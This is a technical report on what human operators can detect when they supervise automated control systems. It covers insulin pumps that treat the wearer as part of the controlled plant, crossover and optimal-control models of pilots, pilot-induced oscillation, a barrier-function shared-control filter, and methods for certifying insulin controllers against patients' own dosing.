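# What human operators can and cannot detect in autonomous systems they control and form part of

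## Controllers, plants and the people in them

Automated insulin delivery treats type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body stops making insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a control program together take over part of the work of the pancreas. The wearer supervises the system by announcing meals, looking at the readings and stepping in when something seems wrong. The wearer is also what the system regulates, because it is meant to keep their blood glucose steady. Researchers have studied for decades what pilots, drivers and power-plant operators notice and miss when they supervise automation, but the aircraft or reactor being controlled is separate from the operator's body.

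Suppose a patient sees that their glucose has stayed above 250 mg/dL for two hours, where 180 is the usual upper limit. The pump's log shows every dose delivered, and no alarm has sounded. Dinner may have held more carbohydrate than the patient entered, stress may have raised their glucose, or the sensor may be reading wrong. The thin tube under the skin may also have kinked or slipped, so that insulin left the pump without reaching the blood. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* calls this kind of failure common in pump therapy. The log fits all of these causes because it records what the pump pushed out, not what the body absorbed. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, describe the same ambiguity, since a patient can end up short of insulin either by eating without telling the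 controller or because the pump or controller has malfunctioned. The patient can tell from the screen that glucose is too high for the insulin in the log, but can tell little about the cause.

### The loop and its parts

In control engineering, the *plant* is the physical process under control, here the patient's glucose metabolism. Its *state* is the set of quantities that describe its condition at a given moment. *Operational Safety in Human-in-the-loop Human-in-the-plant Autonomous Systems* (Banerjee, Maity and colleagues, 2024) uses three: glucose as the sensor reads it, the concentration of insulin in the fluid between the cells, and the concentration of insulin in the blood plasma. The *sensor*, a continuous glucose monitor worn on the skin, measures only the glucose. The *actuator*, the part that acts on the plant, is the pump. The *controller* is whatever turns observations into actions,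 whether software or a person. In the *feedback* loop, a dose changes glucose, the sensor registers the change, and the next dose depends on it.

A *disturbance* is an influence on the plant that the controller did not command. *Security, extensibility, and redundancy in the Metabolic Operating System* (2024) lists exercise, the timing of food and insulin, the mix of nutrients, stress and caffeine, all of which affect glucose unpredictably.

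*Delay* is another difficulty. The sensor reads tissue fluid, where glucose lags behind the blood, and insulin takes time to pass from under the skin into the circulation. *Fully closed-loop systems*, a 2026 article on doing without meal announcements, describes this slowness as a main difficulty because the controller has to react very fast once glucose is already climbing. Delay matters just as much when glucose is low. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a 2024 British guideline, warns staff not to treat low glucose by suspending the pump alone, because that works too slowly, and says the patient should take 15 g of fast-acting carbohydrate. An insulin pump can only lower glucose or stop lowering it, so the patient becomes the actuator when glucose has to be raised quickly.

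Most of the time the pump supplies background (basal) insulin, which the body needs even without food. Some systems raise and lower a preset rate, while others give tiny doses called micro boluses, commonly every five minutes. According to the 2026 review *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, the controller uses the current glucose reading, its rate of change and a forecast that usually reaches 30 to 60 minutes ahead, and glucose targets range from 87 to 180 mg/dL across systems.

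A meal requires much more insulin than this, and sooner, so the patient enters its carbohydrate content and the pump delivers a meal dose. Every system in that review works this way except the iLet Bionic Pancreas, whose user announces the meal in rough terms instead of counting carbohydrates.

A correction dose brings down glucose that is already high. Systems differ in who gives it, and sources differ in what they count as a correction. In the research system whose data Ngabonziza and colleagues analysed, a correction could add at most 2 units to a meal dose, and only when glucose was above 150 mg/dL. The 2026 review says all current systems give automatic corrections, counting those folded into the micro boluses. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, a 2023 review, counts only separate doses, so it reports no automatic correction boluses in two commercial systems, CamAPS FX and Omnipod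 5, though both vary the background rate a great deal. A controller may therefore already be correcting a patient's high glucose without any event in the log labelled as a correction.

### Supervising a controller

Engineers called the patient's job *supervisory control* long before closed-loop pumps reached the market. In the strict sense that *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives the term, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop through sensors and effectors. A broader sense includes computers that only process data for display, or that turn a command into detailed actions without immediate feedback. The two may look alike to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer and may not know whether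 it is adjusting to results or simply running through its instructions.

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience. An insulin pump user, for example, agrees settings with a clinician, enters a meal, glances at the readings, takes over with a syringe if the pump fails, and changes a setting after a bad week. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, draws two nested loops, an inner one in which the computer acts on the process and reads it, and an outer one in which the operator does the same with the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy add that such systems are so complex, and do so much on their own, that the supervisor cannot be aware of everything in them at once.

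*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) defines terms for how much control a person has over each action. A person *in the loop* approves every action before the system carries it out, which suits slow, discrete decisions such as planning a trajectory. A person *on the loop* receives status updates and gives guidance while the system acts independently. When the person is *out of the loop*, the system observes and acts alone, perhaps after initial instructions.

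A pump user can pass through all three in one night. The pump delivers the meal dose only when the patient commands it. It delivers micro boluses without a command, though the patient can stop them. While the patient sleeps, the controller runs alone unless an alarm wakes them. Banerjee and colleagues nonetheless describe the pump user as in the loop, since the patient starts and stops the automation and can add inputs by hand. From here on, this report uses "human-in-the-loop" in that wide sense, to mean that a person's decisions form part of the control.

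Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" has become a way to sound safe. They criticize its use for AI decision systems in fields such as health care and finance, where outcomes do not routinely flow back to the sources of the data, so there is no loop for a human to be in. They do not object to its use for systems like Sheridan's, in which information comes up from sensors and instructions go back down to actuators. Their distinction between an information loop and a control loop is also useful for insulin pumps. A parent who follows a child's glucose on a phone but cannot command the pump is only in the information loop.

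People put a human in the loop partly because they expect the human to catch errors. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, gives that person two functions, to identify and correct misbehaviour and to be accountable if the system does harm. His example of the first is a drone operator who, "it is hoped", will notice that the software has mistaken a civilian for a combatant. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the operator can detect.

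### Being part of the plant

Sheridan's diagrams have the operator at the top, the controlled process at the bottom and the computer in between. With an insulin pump, the same person is at both ends. Banerjee and colleagues call this *human-in-the-plant*, meaning that the user monitors and decides but is also part of the physical plant that the system controls. Some of the patient's actions, such as changing a setting, go through the controller. Others, such as eating a snack, affect the body directly whether or not the controller has a record of them, so the equations for the plant need an extra input. The patient can also get information that no display provides, by feeling unwell as glucose falls. But unlike an autopilot failure, very low glucose can leave the supervisor confused or unconscious.

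The wording of Banerjee and colleagues' definition suggests a test for other machines. The controller must steer some quantity in the person's own body, and the actuator must change that quantity. Being at risk from the machine or sitting inside it is not enough. Banerjee and colleagues had medical devices in mind, so the conclusions below about other machines are inferences from their definition, not their findings.

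A patient with an insulin pump passes this test easily. The system steers the patient's glucose, typically towards 120 mg/dL, and the pump delivers insulin into the same body that the sensor is attached to.

A powered exoskeleton is a wearable frame whose motors help to move the limbs. A controller that controls the angle of the exoskeleton's knee joint also moves the wearer's knee, and the weight and muscles of the leg affect how the joint responds, so the wearer is part of the plant. Someone who walks to work in an exoskeleton is also its supervisor, because they can change its mode or switch it off. In a rehabilitation clinic, a therapist may have that role instead.

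By this test, a driver using lane keeping and adaptive cruise control is not part of the plant. The controller regulates the car's speed and its position in the lane. The driver's hands on the wheel add an input, and the driver can be hurt if the control fails, but the controller has no target value for anything in the driver's body. A borderline case is a car in which a camera tracks the driver's gaze and software sounds warnings to bring it back to the road. Gaze is then a controlled quantity, so the driver is part of the plant for that loop.

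The airline pilot is the clearest negative case, because the autopilot steers heading, altitude and speed, and the pilot's body contributes little but weight to the plant. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system looks like a harder case. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Hobbs and Li, who describe the system, put the number of pilots it has saved at 13. The manoeuvre presses hard on the pilot's body, but its goal concerns the aircraft and the ground. The system also reverses Sheridan's arrangement, because the human flies and the automation monitors.

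Authors use these terms more loosely than this. Banerjee and colleagues refer to autonomous systems in general in their title, but the case they study is insulin delivery. Ngabonziza and colleagues group driver assistance, wearable health monitors, gesture interfaces and insulin delivery together as "human-centric", a label that applies whether or not the controller acts on anyone's body. *Empowering cyberphysical systems of systems with intelligence* (2021) counts even a system that passively monitors a person's pose or biometrics and acts on the result as human-in-the-loop. The person being monitored may decide nothing, and if the action aims to change what the sensor measured, "in the plant" describes them better. Studies of pilots and drivers are relevant to the patient as a supervisor, but they provide little evidence about a supervisor whose own meals are an input to the plant.

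### Four meanings of detection

A patient can detect a fault in several senses. They may *notice a change*, seeing that glucose has gone up and stayed up. They may *recognise it as a fault* rather than the ordinary result of a large dinner. They may *identify the cause* as the tube and not the sensor, the settings or the food. And they may do this *in time to act*, which matters for a failed tube because, as *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* warns, prolonged high glucose may lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a serious metabolic complication. Sheridan, in *Automation*, similarly treats monitoring, diagnosing and intervening as separate functions of a supervisor, and a person can be good at one and poor at another.

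A patient with high glucose who suspects the pump's tube can replace it without proof, since users replace it every few days anyway. Giving extra insulin is riskier because the safe dose depends on whether the tube has failed. Dose calculators in pumps allow for insulin on board, which is earlier insulin that is still active, as *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator* explains. They can count only the insulin that was pumped, so if it leaked away, the count is too high and the suggested correction too small. If the tube is sound and the patient overrides the calculator with a large dose, glucose may fall dangerously low a few hours later.

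Three things limit what the patient can detect. The first is the *signals*. If a kinked tube and an unrecorded snack leave the same trace in the data, neither the patient nor an engineer with the full log can tell them apart without a further measurement or a trial action. The second is the *mental model*, the patient's understanding of how the system works. A patient who thinks "delivered" means "absorbed" has no reason to suspect the tube, however suggestive the readings. The third is *attention*. A patient with adequate data and a sound understanding still misses the fault while asleep or busy. Each limit needs its own remedy, because training cannot add information missing from a signal, and a new sensor does not help a patient who neither looks at the reading nor hears an alarm.

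## Models of the human as a controller

A patient who reads a glucose level and decides how to respond is acting as a controller. Much of the mathematics used to model people in that role comes from *tracking* tasks, in which someone continuously moves a stick or wheel to keep an aircraft or a marker on target. Most participants in these studies were skilled and gave the task their full attention, so the results show what an operator can do under good conditions. Only some of the results apply to supervising an insulin pump, which is a different kind of work.

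### The crossover model

Some early aviation researchers thought a mathematical model of the pilot was almost out of reach. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) quotes a report from before the Second World War which argued that pilots change their methods to suit each aircraft, so a law that fits a pilot in one aircraft may not fit the same pilot in another. The crossover model accounts for this adaptation by describing the pilot and the machine together, because the combination changes much less than the pilot does.

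McRuer and Krendel introduce the model with experiments in which a person watched a moving marker and used a hand control to hold it on a fixed line. The marker showed the *error*, the gap between a randomly wandering target and the output of a simulated machine. The target had to look random because people anticipate a pattern once they recognise it. Depending on the run, the control set the machine's position, speed or acceleration, and in some versions the machine's output would keep growing unless the person kept correcting it. A less practised non-pilot did the position runs, and one highly trained operator did all the others.

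When the control set speed, the operator's movements were close to a scaled copy of the error about 0.14 seconds earlier. When it set position, the person responded to the error accumulated over time. When it set acceleration, the operator responded to how fast the error was changing, and the delay rose to about 0.43 seconds. Each time the person supplied what the machine lacked, and the overall result was nearly the same. The output moved towards the target at a speed proportional to the error a moment before:

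dm/dt = ω_c · e(t − τ)

Here m is the machine's output, e is the error, τ is the total effective delay, and ω_c measures how strongly person and machine together respond. Engineers usually write the same relation in terms of frequency:

Y_p · Y_c ≈ (ω_c / jω) e^(−jωτ)

Y_p stands for the person and Y_c for the machine. The symbol ω is the frequency of an oscillation in radians per second, with 2π radians to a cycle, and j is the square root of −1, which is used to represent timing. The fraction means that the person and machine together respond strongly to slow errors and weakly to fast ones, in both cases a quarter of a cycle late. The exponential adds a further lag that grows with frequency. At the *crossover frequency*, ω_c, the response is as large as the error.

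McRuer and Krendel estimated the delays in the introductory examples by eye, sliding one trace over another. Stronger support comes from frequency analysis of many later experiments. In *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems*, McRuer, Graham and colleagues (1965) aimed to validate and extend an earlier model of this type by varying both the machine and the target signal. McRuer and Krendel find the crossover form in most of the data they collect, but only near the crossover frequency. The form fits poorly far above or below that frequency, but this usually has little effect on the whole loop's behaviour. Lu, in a thesis at Delft University of Technology, likewise concludes that performance and control behaviour are most sensitive to changes in the machine in the crossover region. Part of the person's output has no steady relation to the error. McRuer and Krendel treat this *remnant*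 as noise that the person adds.

This adaptation can make changes in the machine harder to detect. If the machine becomes harder to control and the operator compensates, target-following may look almost as good as before. The change then appears mainly in the operator's longer delays and greater effort. According to McRuer and Krendel, compensating also reduces the operator's capacity to cope with the unexpected.

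An engineer who tries to measure the operator can also end up measuring the machine. If the target stands still and the error comes only from the machine's response to the operator's own noise, the ratio of the operator's output to the error is −1/Y_c, where Y_c is the machine's transfer function, whatever the operator is like. McRuer and Krendel warn that treating this ratio as a measurement of the operator is perhaps the most common mistake in the field. To avoid it, the experimenter needs a strong signal from outside the control loop.

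The display used in these experiments (a *compensatory* display) shows only the difference between target and output, so the operator also can't tell a jump in the target from a jump in the machine's output. A *pursuit* display shows target and output separately. Wasicko, McRuer and Magdaleno studied pilots using both types in *Human Pilot Dynamic Response in Single-Loop Systems with Compensatory and Pursuit Displays*.

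### Delay and pilot-induced oscillation

In a steady oscillation, a correction that arrives half a cycle late (a lag of 180 degrees) pushes in the wrong direction. The *phase margin* is 180 degrees minus the lag at the crossover frequency. The fraction in the crossover model contributes 90 degrees of lag, so the phase margin is 90 degrees minus ω_cτ (converted from radians to degrees).

McRuer and Krendel show an ω_c of 3.25 radians per second and a τ of 0.33 seconds for a machine with acceleration control. With similar values of 3 and 0.3, the delay adds a phase lag of 0.9 radians, or about 52 degrees, which leaves a phase margin of about 38 degrees. The equation above predicts that the swings after a disturbance will shrink by half about every half second.

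If a slow actuator or flight computer adds 0.2 seconds of delay and the pilot carries on as before, the total delay uses up about 86 degrees of phase and the margin falls to about 4 degrees. The swings take more than ten seconds to halve. At a total delay of about 0.52 seconds, ω_cτ reaches π/2, the margin is zero, and the oscillation continues indefinitely with a period of about two seconds; with any more delay, it grows.

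This is the basic mechanism of *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which an aircraft swings back and forth because of the pilot's efforts to steady it. If the nose is too high, the pilot pushes the stick forward and, because the response is late, keeps pushing. By the time the full effect arrives, the nose is already dropping, and the pilot pulls back, again too late. The aircraft may be steady when nobody touches the stick, and the same pilot may have no trouble flying an aircraft that responds faster.

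If the pilot responds more gently, halving ω_c from 3 to 1.5, the phase margin recovers to about 47 degrees even with the delay still at 0.5 seconds. But McRuer and Krendel derive a rule of thumb that the average squared error is proportional to 1/ω_c², so halving ω_c doubles the typical error. A pilot close to the runway has good reason not to accept that. A pilot who blames the aircraft and responds more aggressively makes things worse, because at this delay, raising ω_c about 5 percent above 3 removes the remaining margin.

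The worked example leaves out much of what happens in a real aircraft. McRuer and Krendel note that studying how slack or friction in the control system affects these oscillations often also requires a detailed model of the pilot's muscles and limbs. The example also keeps the pilot's response fixed when the delay increases, but a pilot with time to adapt would probably respond less strongly.

### The optimal control model

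The crossover model describes the result of a pilot's skill but not what the pilot believes about the aircraft. David Kleinman, Sheldon Baron and William Levison developed a model that includes those beliefs. Baron explains in *A Brief Overview of the Theory and Application of the Optimal Control* that they assumed a well-trained, well-motivated operator performs nearly as well as possible, given human limitations and the operator's understanding of the task.

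In the model, the operator sees the displayed quantities after a delay and with random noise added. From these, the operator makes the best estimate of what the system is doing now, using an *internal model* of how the system responds and what disturbances to expect. The operator then chooses the action that best serves a stated goal, such as keeping the error small without moving the stick too much. The operator's movement is also noisy and limited in speed.

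Leaving out the delay, the estimating step looks like this. Let x be the true state of the system, u the operator's command and y what the operator sees. The system follows dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and y = Cx plus noise. The operator's estimate, x̂, follows

dx̂/dt = Âx̂ + B̂u + L(y − Cx̂)

A and B describe how the real system behaves, and Â and B̂ are the operator's beliefs about it. The term y − Cx̂ is the *residual*, the difference between what the operator sees and what they expected. L sets how far each residual shifts the estimate. A *Kalman filter*, the standard method for this kind of estimate, uses the L that minimises the remaining uncertainty.

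The usual version sets Â = A and B̂ = B, so that the operator's model is correct. Subtracting the two equations shows how much depends on this. The gap between the true and estimated states, ε = x − x̂, follows

dε/dt = (Â − LC)ε + (A − Â)x + (B − B̂)u + noise

If the operator's internal model is correct, the middle two terms vanish, and a residual that persists is good evidence of something the model leaves out, such as a fault or an unexpected disturbance. If the model is wrong, those terms remain, and the operator's own commands can produce unexpected responses in a machine that has no fault. If a control surface loses half its effect, B halves while B̂ stays the same, so each command produces less movement than the operator expects. A gust could produce a similar residual for a while, and the operator cannot tell from the residual alone which of the two caused it.

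An operator's internal model can also be wrong without the operator noticing, because the term with L keeps pulling the estimate back towards what the operator sees, and performance may stay acceptable. Baron describes how the model of the operator represents attention divided among several displays as extra noise on each. A Kalman filter gives less weight to a noisier observation, so an operator who looks at a display less relies more on the internal model, even if it is wrong.

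Baron, who helped develop the model, reports that it agrees well with experiments. In three basic tracking tasks, it reproduced both the operators' control strategy and their randomness, with nearly the same settings for human limitations each time. For a short-runway landing task, Kleinman and a colleague made their predictions before comparing them with the test data, so the very good match is stronger evidence than a fit made afterwards.

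These successes mostly concern people who had learned the system they were controlling. Baron lists the perfect internal model among the method's limitations, saying it "works quite well for trained operators" but can cause problems with beginners. Another weakness is that people may pursue a different goal from the one the theorist wrote down. Control engineers have also written equations for an operator whose internal model is wrong, but someone must specify the error in advance, and nobody knows that error when a patient misunderstands a pump.

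Even skilled people sometimes have wrong models. *Effects of model inaccuracies on reaching movements with intermittent control* (2019) gives the examples of lifting something lighter than expected and trying to turn a locked steering wheel. In both cases the person feels the error almost immediately. A patient who takes a correction dose may wait an hour or more to see whether it worked as expected, and a meal or a walk in the meantime could explain any difference.

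### From tracking to supervision

A tracking pilot adjusts the stick continuously, while a pump user may do nothing for hours before announcing a meal or deciding to replace a tube. The difference is partly one of degree, since tracking is not perfectly smooth either. McRuer and Krendel found that movements became more pulse-like with acceleration control, and Gaines, in *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller*, reviews further evidence of discontinuous behaviour. But a decision to change a tube has no crossover frequency, and three interventions a day are too few to estimate a phase margin. Researchers who model patients' own decisions often use other tools, such as Markov chains and fuzzy rules.

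The figures of 3 radians per second and 0.3 seconds describe fast hand control, so they do not apply to the patient. McRuer and Krendel describe their measurements as close to the best a pilot can do, made with highly motivated, well-trained men in benign surroundings. The relation between delay and the strength of a correction does apply to the patient, at least roughly. In the crossover model, an oscillation at the edge of stability has a period of four times the delay. If glucose responded to insulin after a pure delay of one hour, repeated overcorrection could keep it swinging with a period of four hours. Insulin acts gradually, so this is only an illustration. Still, a patient who gives a second correction before the first has had time to work is making the same mistake as the pilot who keeps pushing the stick.

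The estimating part of the optimal control model transfers more directly, because estimating and acting are separate steps. A researcher can replace the rule for moving the stick with a rule for deciding, for instance, whether a reading is within limits. Baron reports that Gai and Curry did this for failure detection, in a simple laboratory task and in a simulated automatic landing approach, and that their predicted detection times agreed well with the observed times. In the landing study, people monitored several instruments while the automation flew, which is much closer to a patient's situation than tracking is.

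Baron also describes a model by Muralidharan and Baron of ground operators who supervise several remotely piloted vehicles, making discrete decisions and only infrequently controlling the vehicles directly. When he wrote, nobody had tested that model against experimental data. So the evidence for the method is good when prepared people watch for short periods. When someone with other things to do supervises for months, the evidence supports the model's general structure but not its numbers.

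### A shared-control model with the pilot inside it

In *shared control*, a person and an automatic system act on the same machine at once. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) includes a state for the person in the equations for such a system. In its example, an F-16 receives the sum of the pilot's and the automation's commands. Four variables describe the aircraft: changes in its speed, angle of attack, pitch rate and pitch angle. A fifth describes the pilot and carries the effect of recent errors into the present command. All five evolve together, so the automation changes the pilot's behaviour by changing what the aircraft does.

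Some shared-control systems set how much the automation helps by tracking the operator's workload. Uzun and Yildiz identify a flaw in this method when the permitted workload range depends on how the aircraft is flying. Faulty help alters the flight, which changes both the workload and its permitted range, so the system can keep accepting the faulty help. This happened to their own earlier method in a simulation with a steadily drifting fault.

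They solve this by calculating a second flight alongside the real one, with the same pilot model and target but no automation, and taking the limits from that. A *barrier function*, a quantity that is positive inside the allowed region and zero at its edge, enforces each limit. The controller lets this quantity fall only at a rate that shrinks as the edge gets closer, so the system can never cross it. One barrier keeps workload above a floor, another keeps it below a ceiling, and a third keeps the real flight close to the calculated one. Many times a second, a filter picks the command closest to the automation's original command that satisfies all three. Turning the automation off always satisfies them, so a safe command is always available.

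Uzun and Yildiz prove that a system that starts inside these limits stays inside them. The limits do not directly cover stalling or hitting the ground. "Safe" here means close to what the modelled pilot would have done alone, so if that pilot would have flown badly, the guarantee keeps the aircraft close to bad flying. Uzun and Yildiz also define workload narrowly, as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change. Because the filter regulates this measure of the pilot's activity, the pilot becomes a borderline part of the plant, like the driver whose gaze a car tries to direct.

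The method was tested in simulation on a pitch-tracking task, once with helpful automation and once with each of four faults. The table shows the change in tracking error compared with the modelled pilot flying alone.

| Automation in Uzun and Yildiz's simulations | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
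| Acting in reverse | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter removed most of the harm from every fault without identifying the fault or relying on the pilot to notice it. It also removed more than half of the benefit of automation that worked, because it limits any departure from the unaided pilot, good or bad.

The proof assumes that the designer has a linear model of the pilot with the right constants. It also assumes that the pilot flying alone is stable, which rules out pilot-induced oscillation. The filter must also be given the target the pilot is trying to follow and how it is changing. The simulation replaced the pilot with the same equation that the filter used for its comparison flight, so the two matched perfectly.

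The central finding behind the crossover model is that real pilots adapt when the machine changes, but the pilot in these equations has fixed constants. If a real pilot changed strategy or froze, the comparison flight would no longer show what that pilot would do alone. The filter would count the pilot's own change as an effect of the automation, and turning the automation off might no longer bring the system back within its limits.

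## Models of the human as part of the plant

Uzun and Yildiz model the pilot only as someone who moves a stick. An insulin pump user decides on a dose, absorbs it and later feels its effects, so a model of the whole system has to include the person's body as well as their decisions. Banerjee and colleagues built a framework that treats the patient's mind and body and the controller as one system. Banerjee, Lamrani and Gupta (2025), in *Synthesizing Operationally Safe Controllers*, applied it to insulin delivery and to a car's braking system.

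### Mind, body and controller

The framework has three two-way exchanges. Between mind and body, the patient eats or takes extra insulin, and the body produces sensations such as shakiness when glucose is low. Between body and controller, the sensor sends readings to the controller, and the pump delivers insulin to the body. Between mind and controller, the patient looks at readings and charts and changes settings in response. A clinician may advise the patient on food and settings.

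Banerjee and colleagues sort the patient's actions by whether the patient tells the controller about them, whether they follow a clinician's guidance, and whether they change the controller's configuration. These distinctions matter because engineers certify a controller as safe for an "average user" who behaves in a particular way. Real users who don't get the promised results often adjust their doses or settings to compensate. Even when they do so on a clinician's advice, their behaviour may differ from what the engineers assumed.

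### The patient's input as a function of the state

The usual equation for certifying a controller is

dX/dt = f(X) + g(X)π(X)

X is the patient's state: glucose, insulin in the tissue fluid and insulin in the plasma. f(X) is how the state would change without a dose from the controller, π(X) is the dose the controller chooses in that state, and g(X) describes how a dose affects the state. Banerjee and colleagues add the patient's own input, u_ex:

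dX/dt = f(X) + g(X)(π(X) + u_ex)

An equation is *control-affine* if the input is only multiplied by a function of the state and then added. Both of these equations are control-affine, although Banerjee and colleagues say that human actions violate the "control affine assumption". If w is the total input, π(X) + u_ex, the second equation becomes dX/dt = f(X) + g(X)w, which has the same form as the first.

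The assumption that fails is a different one, which they group under the same name. Certification commonly treats meals and extra doses as random noise with a known distribution, independent of the patient's state. But patients take correction doses because their glucose is high. A common rule divides the excess by a correction factor, CF, which is how far one unit of insulin should lower glucose:

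u_ex = (G − 120)/CF

With a correction factor of 20 mg/dL per unit, a patient takes 2 units at 160 mg/dL and 5 units at 220. The patient is then a second feedback controller, responding to the same glucose readings as the pump. The patient's large doses come when the pump is also giving more insulin, and together they can push glucose too low. If u_ex were independent noise, a large extra dose would be as likely at 90 mg/dL as at 220. A proof that π is safe alone, or with random extra doses, therefore does not show that π is safe when the patient follows this rule.

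Most people eat dinner at about the same time whatever their glucose is, so dinner behaves somewhat like an outside disturbance, but a snack taken to treat low glucose is a response to the system's state. The framework therefore models spontaneous events and responses separately.

### The Bergman minimal model

To use these equations, an engineer needs a specific f and g. Banerjee and colleagues take theirs from the minimal model, which Richard Bergman and Claudio Cobelli developed in the summer of 1978. *Origins and History of the Minimal Model of Glucose Regulation* (Bergman, 2021) explains that they wanted the simplest model that fitted the data and whose constants they could calculate from a single test on one person. In that test, researchers injected glucose into a vein and took blood samples every minute for three hours. Bergman and Cobelli began with a model in which glucose simply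 decayed and added complexity step by step, but no version fitted the data unless insulin acted after a delay.

The glucose equation, in the form given by *Modeling the effect of the cephalic phase of insulin secretion*, is

dG/dt = −(S_G + Z)G + S_G·G_b + R_a/(V_G·BW)

G is glucose in the blood and G_b is its baseline. The two terms containing S_G pull glucose back towards the baseline even when insulin does not rise, an effect Bergman named *glucose effectiveness*. The term −ZG is the glucose that insulin removes or keeps the liver from releasing, and it grows with the amount of glucose present. Z is the effect of insulin that has reached the tissues. Most papers call it X, but here X already means the whole state. R_a is the rate at which glucose from a meal enters the blood. We divide it by body weight, BW, and by V_G, the volume glucose spreads through per kilogram, to convert it from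 an amount to a concentration.

*Lipid Composition of Cell Membranes and Its Relevance in Type 2 Diabetes* gives typical values for volunteers without diabetes. Glucose effectiveness (S_G) is about 0.021 per minute, and the rise in insulin after a carbohydrate load adds about 0.036 per minute. Insulin therefore accounts for about 63 percent of the fall in glucose, and glucose effectiveness accounts for the rest.

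The second equation contains the delay:

dZ/dt = −p₂Z + p₂S_I(I − I_b)

I is plasma insulin and I_b is its baseline. Insulin above the baseline gradually builds up the effect Z, and the term −p₂Z makes the effect wear off. The constant p₂ sets the speed of both. S_I is *insulin sensitivity*, or how strongly a given amount of insulin lowers glucose. Bergman's group later traced the delay to the slow movement of insulin from the blood into the fluid around the cells.

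*A Survey of Insulin-Dependent Diabetes* includes a third equation, for insulin in the plasma, with a term for insulin released by the pancreas. For a pump user with type 1 diabetes, a simple version replaces that release with the pump's delivery:

dI/dt = −nI + u/V_I

The body clears insulin at rate n, and u is the insulin delivered, which spreads through a volume V_I. In this version, insulin enters the blood directly instead of being absorbed from under the skin. This is a weakness for fault detectors built on the model, because a kinked tube blocks insulin before it reaches the blood.

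The equation with u_ex fits some human actions better than others. An extra dose of insulin enters the model's third equation alongside the pump's dose, as π(X) + u_ex implies. A meal enters the glucose equation, so it needs a separate term; adding carbohydrate to an insulin dose would make no physical sense. The system stays control-affine.

Exercise raises insulin sensitivity (S_I) and so changes the effect of every insulin dose. *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of someone who exercises hard right after eating. The patient has reported the meal and taken the recommended dose, but that dose can now cause dangerously low glucose.

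### From a patient's records to a certificate

Banerjee and colleagues first model spontaneous events with a *Markov chain*, a set of states in which the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current one. Their chain for insulin users has one state each for small, medium and large meals. They find the probabilities by counting. If a patient ate 200 small meals and followed 20 of them with a large one, the probability of moving from a small meal to a large one is 0.1. They then use a chosen probability p to decide which events are likely enough to keep.

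Next they use a *fuzzy inference system* to model how the patient responds. It is a set of rules, such as "if glucose is high and little insulin is active, take a large dose", whose conditions can be partly true. A reading of 190 mg/dL might count as partly high and partly normal, and the predicted dose blends the rules that apply. A learning program fits the rules to the patient's records to predict the dose from average glucose, active insulin and carbohydrate eaten.

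They then calculate the range of doses that these rules could produce, given the likely events and a range of starting states. To do this, they rewrite the rules as a *hybrid system*, which combines gradual change with sudden jumps, and run the program Flow* on it. Flow* computes an outer bound that includes every dose the rules could give, and may include some they never would.

The last step is to find a controller that stays safe for every input within that bound. Here they rely on a mathematical tool for proving stability, the control Lyapunov function. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes the idea as reducing a complicated system to a one-dimensional one that is easy to analyse. The single quantity, V, is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If the controller can always make V fall fast enough, the system heads for the target. With the patient's input included,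 and away from the target itself, the condition is

∇V·f(X) + ∇V·g(X)(π(X) + u_ex) < −λV

The left side is the rate at which V changes. Its first part comes from the body itself and its second from the combined doses. The right side requires V to fall at least in proportion to its size, with λ setting the minimum rate.

A *control Lyapunov barrier function* combines this with keeping the system within set limits, as the barrier functions in Uzun and Yildiz's filter do. If one level of V marks the edge of a safe set C, and V always falls, a state that starts inside C cannot leave it. Engineers call this property *forward invariance*.

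Banerjee and colleagues train a neural network to produce V and a new controller, π_NN. The training penalises both violations of the condition on V and doses that differ from the existing controller's. They need to know what doses the existing controller gives, but not how it chooses them. The network takes in one day of data at a time, with 288 values for each of the three state variables. Training took 22 hours on an eight-core computer.

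A trained network is weaker evidence than a proof, because the proof requires the condition to hold at every state in C, while training tests it only at particular states. The network could fail between them, and Banerjee and colleagues describe no separate check that rules this out.

### Theorem 1 and the meaning of p

Theorem 1 states that if a suitable V exists for every state in C, then C is forward invariant under π_NN with probability p, even with the patient's inputs. The existing controller has the same guarantee if it also satisfies the condition on V. Banerjee and colleagues word the result slightly differently in the conference version: if the patient's actions lie in the "p-domain of attraction" of the patient model, the controller meets its safety requirements with probability at least p.

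The meaning of p is less clear. Banerjee and colleagues explain it as a cut-off for how common an action must be before the design has to handle it. A lower p requires safety for more unusual actions, which makes V harder to find. They use p = 0.95 for insulin delivery. But if 50 percent of a patient's meals are small, 46 percent are medium and 4 percent are large, no single size makes up 95 percent of meals, so a cut-off applied to each size separately would leave nothing to cover.

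When they describe the calculation, they apply p to the chance that an event will ever happen. That has the opposite problem. As long as the patient keeps moving among all three meal sizes, a large meal is certain to come eventually, so the cut-off excludes nothing.

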